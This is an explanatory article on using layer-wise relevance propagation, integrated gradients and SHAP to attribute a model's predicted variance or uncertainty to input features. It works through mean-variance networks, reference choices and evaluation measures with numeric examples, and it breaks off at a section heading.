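# Layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and SHAP as explanations of model uncertainty

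## What does it mean to explain a model's uncertainty?

Attribution methods explain what a machine-learning model computes. For a single input, such as a house or a photograph, they score each input feature by its contribution to one output of the model. The set of scores is called an attribution. Three well-known methods are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through a neural network layer by layer; integrated gradients (IG), which adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input; and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Their developers built and tested them on predictions.

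Many models also output an estimate of how uncertain their prediction is, and researchers have begun to apply the same methods to that estimate. The result is an uncertainty attribution, which scores each feature by how much it contributes to the uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis system that shows a doctor which patterns in the input make the diagnosis uncertain. It is not yet known whether the methods remain reliable when applied to uncertainty, or how much the choice of method affects which features appear responsible.

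### Three questions about one house

Suppose a model estimates the price of a house at 300,000 euros with a standard deviation of 60,000, while for most houses in the district the standard deviation is near 15,000. A buyer might ask why the estimate is 300,000, and the answer may be floor area and location. The buyer might also ask why the standard deviation is four times the usual one. Floor area could have nothing to do with that. Perhaps the house dates from 1890, and houses of that age sell for very different sums depending on their condition. Finally, the buyer might doubt the explanation itself and ask whether each feature would get the same score if someone retrained the model or measured the rooms slightly differently.

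Uncertainty attribution explains the spread of a prediction. Applied work more often explains the predicted value and only reports the spread. *Predicting Residential Rents in Dakar Using Machine Learning* (2026), for instance, uses SHAP to split each predicted rent into contributions from location, surface area, bedrooms and amenities. It uses separate models to produce intervals meant to contain 80% of rents, with a median width of 376,376 CFA francs. The SHAP scores add up to the predicted rent, so they don't explain why one flat's interval is wider than another's.

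A separate literature studies how stable explanations are. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, add small random disturbances to the input or to the network's weights, recompute the explanation each time, and measure how much the scores vary. *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers, also separates explaining a model's confidence from assessing the stability of its explanations. The two are easy to confuse, partly because under certain conditions the variance of explanations across several models also explains those models' disagreement.

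### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from noise in the data, which more data of the same kind does not remove, and epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone guessing how a coin will land and someone guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be equally unsure, but only the second person could settle the question with a dictionary. In predicting house prices, uncertainty is aleatoric if two houses with identical descriptions sell for different sums because different bidders turned up. If the training data contain only three houses from before 1900, the resulting uncertainty about a fourth is epistemic, and more sales records for such houses would help.

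The border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on which features the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. In the house example, a surveyor's report on condition would make much of the "noise" in old houses' prices predictable. So even when an attribution correctly assigns uncertainty to a building's age, age may be a stand-in for something nobody recorded.

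Researchers also disagree about the terms. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the field uses two concepts to cover too many different ideas, and that different authors use them differently. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) takes a broad view of epistemic uncertainty, which includes uncertainty caused by poor training or the wrong model form. This broad view matters for the failures described below.

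### How a model states its uncertainty

An ordinary regression network, which predicts a number, has a single output unit. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments are central to this subject, adds a second. The last layer of the original network combines d internal features into one number using a column of d weights. A second column, with random starting values, produces a second number from the same features. The first output is now the mean μ(x) of a Gaussian distribution for the target, and the second, called the variance output, is its variance σ²(x). A function such as softplus keeps the variance positive. Predicting a mean and a variance together goes back to 1994 work by Nix and Weigend and by Bishop.

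No training example comes with a variance attached, since each house sells at one price. The network has to learn the variance from its own errors, through a loss called the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Leaving out constants, it is

L = Σᵢ [ log σ²(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² / σ²(xᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is the true price of house i. The fraction is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so a large error costs less where the variance is large. On its own this term would push every variance towards infinity. The logarithm grows with the variance and so puts a price on raising it. Suppose the squared error is 4. A variance of 1 gives a loss of 0 + 4 = 4, a variance of 16 gives 2.77 + 0.25 = 3.02, and a variance of 4 gives 1.39 + 1 = 2.39, which is the minimum. For a single point, then, the best variance equals the squared error, and over many similar houses it equals their average squared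 error.

Iversen and colleagues train first on squared error alone and then switch to the likelihood. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, use a toy problem to show why the order matters. A hundred points scatter around 2 and a hundred around 5, and the model fits a variance for each group but only one mean for both. The loss has two local minima, one with the mean near 2 and a huge variance for the group around 5, and the other with the mean near 5 and a huge variance for the group around 2. Training that starts from a random mean can settle in the worse one. During a warm-up with the variance fixed, all errors count equally, so the mean can reach a reasonable value before the model can reduce the penalty for large errors by raising the variance.

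Another common measure needs no extra output unit. Train M models, give them all the same input, and compute how far their predictions spread:

s² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)²

where yₘ is the prediction of model m and ȳ the average. This is the ensemble variance, which Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, take as their object of explanation. A deep ensemble, the method of *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off.

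If three networks in an ensemble predict a house's price as 280, 300 and 320 thousand, the variance of their predictions is about 267, which gives a standard deviation of about 16 thousand. Each network can also output a variance. The total variance is then the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means, and practitioners usually take the first term as the aleatoric estimate and the second as the epistemic estimate. If each of the three networks predicts a variance of 400, the total is about 667.

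A classifier returns a probability for each class, and the usual summary of its uncertainty is the predictive entropy,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, the maximum, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats a warning from the earlier literature that the entropy of a classifier's output reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged probabilities splits into the members' average entropy and a term for their disagreement. That looks like the same neat division as in regression. It does not always survive contact with data: *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites a deep ensemble trained on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of labelled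 photographs, in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated.

### Why the mean and the variance can have different drivers

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, use a two-feature example that makes the point about as simply as possible. Let

y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of y is a·x₁, and the variance is b²·x₂⁴. Set a = 2 and b = 1, and consider an input with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. The mean is 10 and the variance 1. Raise x₂ to 2 and the mean stays at 10 while the variance rises to 16. Raise x₁ instead and only the mean moves. A correct attribution of the mean gives x₂ a score of zero, and a correct attribution of the variance gives x₁ a score of zero. Someone who had only the usual explanation of the prediction would conclude that x₂ is irrelevant and could drop from the dataset.

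Statisticians call noise that changes with the input heteroscedastic. Iversen and colleagues expect that in real data, the features that affect the noise usually overlap with those that affect the mean. They give a person's age as an example. A model may predict less reliably for some age groups even when the training data include every group in equal numbers, and an explanation of the predictions would not reveal this.

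### A correct explanation of a wrong variance

An attribution describes a number that the network computes. It can describe a variance output perfectly while that output is a poor measure of noise, and there is a simple reason to expect this. The best variance under the likelihood is the average squared error, and an error has two parts. If the true average price for houses of some kind is f(x) and the network's mean is μ(x), the average squared error is

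true noise variance + (f(x) − μ(x))²

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 thousand and the network's mean is off by 20 thousand. The variance output will tend towards 100 + 400 = 500 (in thousands squared), four-fifths of which comes from the error in the network's mean. An attribution of that variance would mostly identify features that make the house hard to fit. Since the output is called aleatoric uncertainty, a reader would take these features for sources of noise and might wrongly decide that more data or a better model wouldn't help.

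*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) constructs this situation with a synthetic curve. The curve has almost no noise on the left but oscillates too fast there for a regularised network to follow. On the right, it is smooth but noisy. A deep ensemble overestimates aleatoric uncertainty on the left. Using an ensemble does not correct the mistake because all its members make much the same errors, so their predictions are similar and the epistemic estimate stays low.

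Training can make the misfit worse. Under the likelihood, a data point's pull on the mean is its error divided by its variance. An error of 2 with a variance of 4 gives a pull of 0.5, while an error of 20 with a variance of 400 gives 0.05, so the point with ten times the error has a tenth of the influence. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. After ten million updates, the network still fitted part of the wave badly and accounted for the remaining error with a high variance. Training on squared error found the right curve in a hundred thousand updates. In a second dataset, on the motion of objects, the network in effect treated as noise the points that recorded physical interactions, which Seitzer and colleagues considered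 the most important to get right.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by the predicted variance raised to the power β. At β = 0 this is the ordinary likelihood loss, and at β = 1 the gradient with respect to the mean is the same as under squared error. They recommend β = 0.5. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, prevent the variance from affecting the mean at all, including through shared layers. They prove that the mean is then as accurate as that of the same network trained without a variance output. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) examines a different rewriting of the loss, which stabilises training but can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

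Others blame regularisation, the penalties that keep a network's functions smooth. Sluijterman and colleagues learned the same sine wave without warm-up once they penalised the variance more heavily than the mean. In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) prove that in very large networks the problem has no well-defined solution unless both the mean and the variance are penalised. They also find a sharp transition between fitting all variation as signal and explaining all of it as noise, with a comparatively narrow stable region between the two and substantial differences between repeated runs. Two teams with the same data could therefore get different variance outputs, and so different uncertainty attributions, even if they used the same attribution method.

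Jordahn and colleagues are less worried about the training problem. They generally did not see it in their experiments and suspect that others caused it by stopping training too early. They saw the opposite error, in which large networks fit the training data so closely that the predicted variances shrink almost to zero. A single scaling factor, estimated on data withheld from training, largely corrected this, since the ranking of inputs by variance was often already right. This error is probably less serious for attribution, because multiplying the variance by a constant does not change which feature scores highest.

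They propose leaving a trained network unchanged and fitting a simple variance predictor on withheld data, using the network's intermediate layers. The last layer may be unsuitable. In the two-feature example, a network trained only on the mean does not need x₂ and may discard it before the last layer, in which case a variance output built on that layer could not respond to the true cause of the noise. On most of their datasets this method matched or beat the alternatives, though β-NLL did better on California Housing, a standard dataset of house prices.

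Before explaining anything, Iversen and colleagues checked that their models were calibrated, meaning that the predicted variances matched the actual errors. This check is necessary and would reveal variances that had shrunk to nearly zero. It cannot reveal misfit, because a variance of 500, of which 100 is noise and 400 is misfit, matches the errors exactly. Stirn and colleagues use a comparison that detects some of these cases. They train the same network on the mean alone, and if it predicts better, part of the original variance came from a poor fit. If both networks miss the same curve, as in the example of Jiménez and colleagues, only data with known noise will reveal the misfit.

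## How do the three methods work, and what changes when the output is a variance?

LRP, IG and SHAP all take a function that returns a single number and divide that number, or a difference between two such numbers, among the inputs. The number doesn't have to be a prediction, so a user can run the same software on a variance output. Iversen and colleagues call this variance feature attribution (VFA) and name the versions VFA-LRP, VFA-IG and VFA-SHAP. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) notes that popular gradient-based methods adapt just as easily to a classifier's uncertainty.

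Interpreting the scores is harder because each method has settings that greatly affect them for a variance but hardly affect them for a nearly linear prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that its scores are meaningful only relative to them. Below, F(x) is the output being explained, either a mean or a variance, and x₁ to xₙ are the features.

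### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP first gives the output unit a relevance equal to the unit's value. It then splits each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until it reaches the inputs. If unit i has activation aᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j, then i contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to j. The relevance of i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

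and bⱼ is the bias, a constant that unit j adds whatever the input. The principle behind the formula, as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) states it, is conservation: the layer below receives exactly as much relevance as the unit had.

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a unit that has no bias and a relevance of 1. The contributions sum to 1, so the inputs receive relevance scores of 3 and −2. If the contributions were 3 and −2.99, the sum would be 0.01 and the scores would be 300 and −299. Practitioners modify the formula to avoid such large scores.

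The epsilon rule adds a small number ε, with the sign of zⱼ, to the denominator. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses ε = 0.001. With a much larger ε of 0.25, the first pair of scores shrinks from 3 and −2 to 2.4 and −1.6. These add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 goes to no input. The gamma rule increases the influence of positive weights by replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ equals w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. If the contribution of 3 comes from a positive weight and that of −2 from a negative one, γ = 0.2 gives scores of 2.25 and −1.25, which still add up to 1. As γ grows, the scores approach 1 and 0. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) identifies this limit as the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative weights. Bley and colleagues use γ = 0.2 at every layer.

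Some relevance also goes to the biases. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the usual treatment, which includes the bias in the denominator but does not pass its share on to the inputs. If the inputs contribute 4 to a unit and the bias contributes 1, the inputs receive four-fifths of the unit's relevance. LRP scores therefore add up only approximately to the output, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023).

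When the output is a variance, LRP can give features scores with the wrong sign at its first step. The network's last operation is often softplus, which turns a number z into log(1 + eᶻ). Suppose one feature contributes −2 to z and another contributes +1, so z is −1 and the variance is 0.31. If LRP starts from the variance and divides by z, the first feature receives (−2/−1) × 0.31 = +0.63 and the second receives −0.31, so the feature that lowers the variance gets the positive score. This happens whenever z is negative, which means the variance is below 0.69. Such variances are not unusual when the target has been rescaled to a variance of 1. Starting from z instead corrects the signs, and is similar to how users of LRP on classifiers start before the final softmax. The scores then add up to z, which is close to the logarithm of the variance when the variance is small.

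### Integrated gradients

IG was developed because the plain gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature, can misidentify which features matter. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a photograph that an image network recognised as a reflex camera with a score of 0.994. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay outside the camera, to its left and above it, and blacking out these areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997. They then scaled the brightness of thirty images from black to normal. For most of the images, the score levelled off at about a fifth of normal brightness, and beyond that point the gradient was small even for pixels that mattered.

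A variance can level off in the same way. If the predicted variance of a house's price rises with the house's age up to 100 years and then stays flat, its gradient with respect to age is zero for a 130-year-old house, even though age may be the only reason the variance is high.

IG therefore starts from a reference x′, which many papers call the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the input:

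IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the gradient belongs to the reference, and at α = 1 to the input itself. The scores have a property known as completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

For a variance output, IG thus divides the variance at the input minus the variance at the reference among the features. A feature whose value equals its reference value always gets a score of zero, because the factor in front of the integral is then zero.

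Software approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. For a linear function the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step is enough. For F = x² between 0 and 2 the exact score is 4, but four steps with the gradient taken at the end of each give 5, and a hundred steps give 4.04. A user may need more steps to explain the variance than to explain the mean. The user can check the result by computing the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, since by completeness the scores should add up to that difference.

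*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a further argument for using gradients. Two networks can compute the same function with different internal wiring, and an explanation of that function should be the same for both. IG meets this requirement, which the paper calls implementation invariance, because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole. LRP does not meet it in general, because its scores depend on how the layers combine their results.

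### SHAP and its value function

SHAP treats the features as players who jointly produce the output. Imagine that the features join one after another, in some order, and record how much the output changes when feature i joins. Its Shapley value is the average change over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that exclude i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half.

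The value function v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. A network cannot run with half its inputs missing, so somebody has to define what the output would be. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the expected output given the known features,

v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S]

where X is a random input from the data. With no features known, this is the average output. With all of them known, it is F(x). SHAP applied to a variance output therefore divides up the variance at the input minus the average variance. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the value function is fixed, only one additive attribution satisfies three properties they consider desirable. One of these is that the scores account for the whole output. Another is that a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

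The proof leaves open the choice of value function, which Sarpong and Commey describe as often the most consequential choice in the method. Instead of computing the conditional expectation above, most software fills in the unknown features with values from other inputs, regardless of the known ones, and averages the results. The two approaches agree when the features are independent, but they can differ when the features are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the variance output is 1 + x₂², which doesn't depend on x₁. At the input (2, 2), the variance is 5, compared with an average of 2. Filling in values regardless of the known features gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 3. The conditional version gives them 0.96 and 2.04, because a high x₁ makes a high x₂ likely, and a high x₂ means a high variance. The score of 0 correctly describes the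 network, but someone who wants to know which features of an input are signs of high variance might prefer the conditional scores.

### Several algorithms share the name

The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so exact computation soon becomes impossible and SHAP algorithms approximate the values instead. At least four of these algorithms appear in work on uncertainty, so one study's results for "SHAP" may not hold in another study that uses a different algorithm.

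Shapley value sampling, which Bley and colleagues use, follows the definition most closely. It draws random orders of the features, fills in the features one at a time in each order, and averages the resulting changes in the output. This is slow for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single order requires 10,000 runs of the network. IG needs between 20 and 300 runs, according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

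KernelSHAP, which Iversen and colleagues use on tables, fits a linear regression. It switches features on and off in many combinations, records v(S) for each, and fits one coefficient per feature. A combination S gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three features weigh 0.25 each and sets of two weigh 0.125. Lundberg and Lee show that with these particular weights the coefficients are the Shapley values.

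DeepSHAP, which Iversen and colleagues use on images, works backwards through the network, as LRP does. For each unit, it compares the activation for the input with the activation for a reference, and divides the difference among the units that feed into it. It is fast, but Lundberg and Lee derive it as an approximation that assumes independent features and a linear network.

The fourth method, GradientSHAP, appears in Schiller and colleagues' experiments on images of handwritten digits. It picks a random reference from the data, takes the gradient at a random point between the reference and the input, multiplies that gradient by the difference between the input and the reference, and averages many such results. With enough samples, this is equivalent to averaging IG over many references, a method also known as Expected Gradients. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with random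 references the scores add up to F(x) minus the mean output at the references. GradientSHAP therefore divides up the same total as SHAP, but does so the way IG does.

Shapley value sampling, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP (unless it runs through every combination) use random sampling, so repeated runs on the same input give slightly different scores. This is partly why Schiller and colleagues consider sampled versions of SHAP unsuitable for covariance explanations of ensembles.

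### One variance, three explanations

A small example shows what the different totals do to the scores. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal features, and suppose a network has learned these outputs exactly:

mean = x₁ + x₂

variance = 1 + x₁² + x₂²

At the input (0, 2), the mean is 2 and the variance is 5. The average variance over the data is 3, since each square averages 1. The table lists the scores of x₁ and x₂. IG starts from zero, and SHAP averages over the data.

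| Output and input | LRP | IG | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Variance at (0, 2) | (0, 4), and 1 in the bias | (0, 4) | (−1, 3) |
| Variance at (0, 0) | (0, 0), and 1 in the bias | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The methods give equivalent results for the mean. For the variance, IG assigns all of the 5 − 1 = 4 to x₂. SHAP divides 5 − 3 = 2 between the inputs. It gives x₂ a score of 3 because 2² is three more than the average square of 1, and x₁ a score of −1 because 0² is one less. IG therefore treats x₁ as irrelevant to the variance at this input, whereas SHAP treats it as lowering the variance.

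At (0, 0) the variance is 1, its minimum, and a user might ask why the model is so certain. IG assigns zero to both features because the input is the reference. LRP leaves the whole variance in the bias. Only SHAP attributes the low variance to the features, which are both closer to zero than usual.

This advantage comes from the choice of reference. IG also gives (−1, 3) and (−1, −1) here if it is averaged over references from the data. But KernelSHAP gives (0, 4) and (0, 0) if the user supplies only the average input as a reference to save time. This shortcut is harmless for a linear output, because the output at the average input equals the average output. For this variance, the value at the average input is 1 and the average is 3, and the gap widens with the number of features. With ten such features, the variance at the average input is still 1, but the average variance is 11. The attributions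 for an input whose variance is 11, the average, would then sum to 10.

The LRP column depends on something else, namely how the network computes a square. The table assumes one squaring unit per input. Bley and colleagues put a squaring layer on top of their ensembles to express the variance of the predictions, but an ordinary variance output has none. Most networks build curves out of rectifiers, units that output z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum

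ReLU(x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₂ − 1)

equals x₂² when x₂ is 0, 1 or 2. At x₂ = 2 both terms are 2. LRP passes the first 2 straight to x₂. In the second rectifier, x₂ contributes 2 and the bias −1, for a sum of 1, so x₂ receives twice the term's relevance, or 4, and the bias receives −2. The score of x₂ is now 6, more than the entire variance of 5. With more and finer rectifiers the curve approaches a true square and the score approaches 8. The gamma rule with γ = 0.2 lowers the 6 to 5.43. IG gives 4 for the coarse version, and its score stays at 4 as the approximation improves.

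So LRP can double a feature's score without visibly changing the variance the network predicts. The ranking stays the same in this example because x₁ is zero. It may change in a network that computes one feature's effect with a squaring unit and another's with rectifiers, or that places its biases differently for the two.

SHAP, unlike the other two methods, also requires a choice of v(S). In the table, v(S) is the average *predicted variance* when only the features in S are known. But someone who doesn't know x₂ also doesn't know the mean, so their uncertainty about the target is greater than this average. v(S) could instead be the full variance of the target given the known features. With nothing known, this is 3 + 2 = 5, where the 2 is the variance of x₁ + x₂. With only x₁ = 0 known it is 3, and with only x₂ = 2 known it is 7. The scores at (0, 2) become (−2, 2), which add up to zero because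 the variance is 5 both when neither feature is known and when both are. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) uses a related idea, with value functions from information theory. One of its experiments concerns which missing features are most worth measuring, and a feature's effect on the mean should clearly count there.

### Why the methods part on curved functions

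For a linear output F = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, LRP gives feature i the score wᵢxᵢ, IG gives wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) and SHAP gives wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). These scores are equal when the reference and the averages are all zero, as they are after the usual centring of the data. Without centring, the scores differ even for a linear function. For example, if a model adds €2,000 to a house's price per square metre, and the house has 120 square metres when the average is 90, LRP gives floor area a score of €240,000 and SHAP gives it €60,000.

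The methods disagree on curved functions for two reasons. First, the function's average over the data no longer equals its value at the average input, so the choice of reference changes the scores even when the data are centred. This accounts for the whole difference between IG and SHAP in the table. Second, the methods divide up interactions differently, even when they share a reference.

A variance of x₁² · x₂, where x₂ is never negative, equals 4 at the input (2, 1). Both IG and the Shapley values use zero as the reference here. With either feature at zero the product is zero, so whichever feature joins last gets the full 4. Each joins last half the time, so the Shapley values are (2, 2). IG follows the line (2α, α) from α = 0 to α = 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 4α², which averages 4/3 along the line, and multiplying by x₁ = 2 gives 8/3. The gradient with respect to x₂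 is x₁² = 4α², which also averages 4/3, and multiplying by x₂ = 1 gives 4/3. The IG scores are therefore (8/3, 4/3). IG gives x₁ twice as much because x₁ is squared and so contributes more of the change along the line. The Shapley values are equal because setting either feature to zero makes the product zero.

IG and Shapley values differ only when the function is fairly complicated. With the same reference, both divide the product x₁ · x₂ equally between the features, and they agree on a sum of one-feature curves because there is no interaction to divide. Sundararajan and colleagues give another case where the methods differ, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). IG assigns the entire value of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from zero, while Shapley values assign one half to each feature. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, and it is hard to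 see what experiment could settle the matter.

Averaging over the data changes the attributions again. Let x₁ be standard normal and x₂ an independent positive feature with mean 1. SHAP then gives (3, 0) at the input (2, 1), because x₂ is at its mean. If x₂ is 3 instead, the Shapley values are (6, 5), while GradientSHAP tends towards (7.67, 3.33). Both pairs add up to 11. A user who switched from Shapley values to GradientSHAP within the same software package would see x₁ go from slightly more important than x₂ to more than twice as important.

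Variances tend to be nonlinear in the features for reasons that don't apply to means. A variance can't be negative, and any linear function that isn't constant becomes negative somewhere, so the network must pass its output through a nonlinear function such as softplus. A variance is also the square of a standard deviation. If the noise has a standard deviation of x₁ + x₂, its variance is x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², which has two squares and an interaction, although the standard deviation is as simple as the mean in the table. In the more complex synthetic data of Iversen and colleagues, the mean is linear in the features, while the standard deviation of the noise is the absolute value of a second-degree polynomial in other features, so the variance contains fourth-degree terms. The three methods can agree on a linear mean and still disagree on the variance from the same network.

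### What should an uncertain input be compared with?

For predictions, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. The difference F(x) − F(x′) is then nearly F(x), so the scores divide up the prediction itself. When the output is a variance and the data are noisy, there may be no input with an output close to zero. In the table's example, no input has a variance below 1. A user could choose the input with the lowest variance as the reference, and the scores would then divide up only the variance above that minimum.

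A neutral reference, meaning an input that contains no information, causes a problem when the output is a variance. An object-recognition model given a black image has no evidence for any object, so a score near zero makes sense. But a model given no information about a house should predict a high variance for its price. Relative to that reference, almost every real house would have a lower variance, so its attribution scores would be mostly negative.

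*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) applies this understanding of "no information" to classifiers. Its reference is a distribution over classes rather than an input. Every class has the same probability, which is the most uncertain prediction possible. The method moves the input step by step so that the model's prediction approaches this distribution, and adds up gradients on the way. In tests on six image networks, where it was used to explain class scores, it improved most clearly on one measure of quality and was only competitive on others. For uncertainty, this kind of reference would suit the question of what makes the model certain. A regression network has no exact equivalent, because a variance has no largest value.

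SHAP and Expected Gradients use the data as the reference, which suits the question of why this input is more uncertain than usual. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, object that in medical imaging, a patient's scan and a randomly chosen other scan are largely unrelated. Each is realistic, but the images halfway between them don't look like any patient. The objection seems to apply to variances too, since training shapes a variance output only where there are data. The predicted variance may be arbitrary halfway between a villa from 1890 and a new studio flat, but IG would still add its gradients there to the explanation.

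Geiger and colleagues also describe a failure caused by the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′). In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, a disease can show up as low values where normal pressure is absent. These values nearly match an all-zero reference, so IG gives the diseased region almost no score. With the same reference, IG would also give almost no score to a dark patch in a photograph, even if the patch made the model uncertain by hiding something.

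Their remedy is to use two different techniques to generate a reference for each scan that resembles it, looks realistic and lacks the disease. They prove that the worst-case error of IG shrinks as the reference gets closer to an ideal one, which differs from the scan only where the disease appears. A closer reference isn't guaranteed to be better in every case, but on artificial data with a known ideal reference, the scores got gradually worse with distance. On three medical datasets, the generated references gave more faithful attributions than black, blurred or random images, and than Expected Gradients with 50 training images. These attributions were also more faithful than the difference between the scan and its healthy version.

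That last comparison is relevant to uncertainty because a tool for generating such references already exists. CLUE, which Iversen and colleagues use as a competing method, searches for a similar input with lower uncertainty, using a second model to keep the result realistic. Its explanation is the difference between the two inputs. If the medical result carries over, CLUE's input would be a better reference for IG. The drawbacks are that this requires training another model and that the scores depend on what counts as realistic under that model.

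For tabular data, it is easier to pick the comparison group by hand. The price estimate in the buyer's example had a standard deviation of 60 thousand, compared with about 15 thousand for the district, so the natural reference for SHAP is other houses in the district. The variances are 3,600 and 225, which leaves a difference of roughly 3,375 for SHAP to divide among the features. The building's age would probably get much of it. If the reference were only other houses from the 1890s, age would get almost no score, even though the house and its predicted variance would be the same.

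## How reliable are the three methods on ordinary predictions?

Attributions are easy to check by hand for a function as simple as x₁ + x₂, but harder for a trained network. LRP, IG and SHAP have known faults on trained networks, even when they explain ordinary predictions. If IG gives equally noisy scores for a house's predicted price and for the variance of that price, the noise is not evidence that IG has a particular problem with variances.

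### Four measures

Suppose only age and floor area affect the price of a house in an artificial dataset. A method gives age a score of 6, floor area 1, bedrooms 2, and the garden and garage 0.5 each. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls on the features known to matter, here (6 + 1)/10 = 0.7. Relevance rank accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Since two features matter, it is the share of the two highest-scoring features that are among them. The two highest scores belong to age and bedrooms, and only age affects the price, so the rank accuracy is 1/2 = 0.5.

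Both measures come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek. They require scores without signs, which researchers get by taking absolute values or squares, among other ways. Squaring the scores above raises the mass accuracy from 0.7 to 0.89, because it gives the largest score more weight.

Feature flipping needs no known answer. It replaces the features with neutral values one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each replacement. If three features contribute 6, 2 and 2 to an output of 10, the correct order gives outputs of 10, 4, 2 and 0. The area under this curve, where smaller is better, is 11, or 0.37 of the maximum of 30. A method that put the most important feature last would give outputs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, and an area of 0.63 of the maximum. The test is weaker when a partly replaced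 input resembles nothing in the training data, because the network's output for it may then be arbitrary.

The local Lipschitz estimate measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly:

L(x) = max_z ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖

Here φ(x) is the list of scores for x, and z ranges over a sample of inputs close to x. Suppose z is at a distance of 0.1 from x and the scores change from (3, 1) to (2.6, 1.3), a distance of 0.5. The ratio is then 5, and if no other z gives a higher ratio, the estimate is 5. A low value means a stable explanation, but not necessarily a correct one. A method that gave every input the same scores would get 0, even though the correct score for a feature with a weight of 5 in a linear model changes by 5 for each unit change in the feature.

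### LRP and IG on rendered scenes

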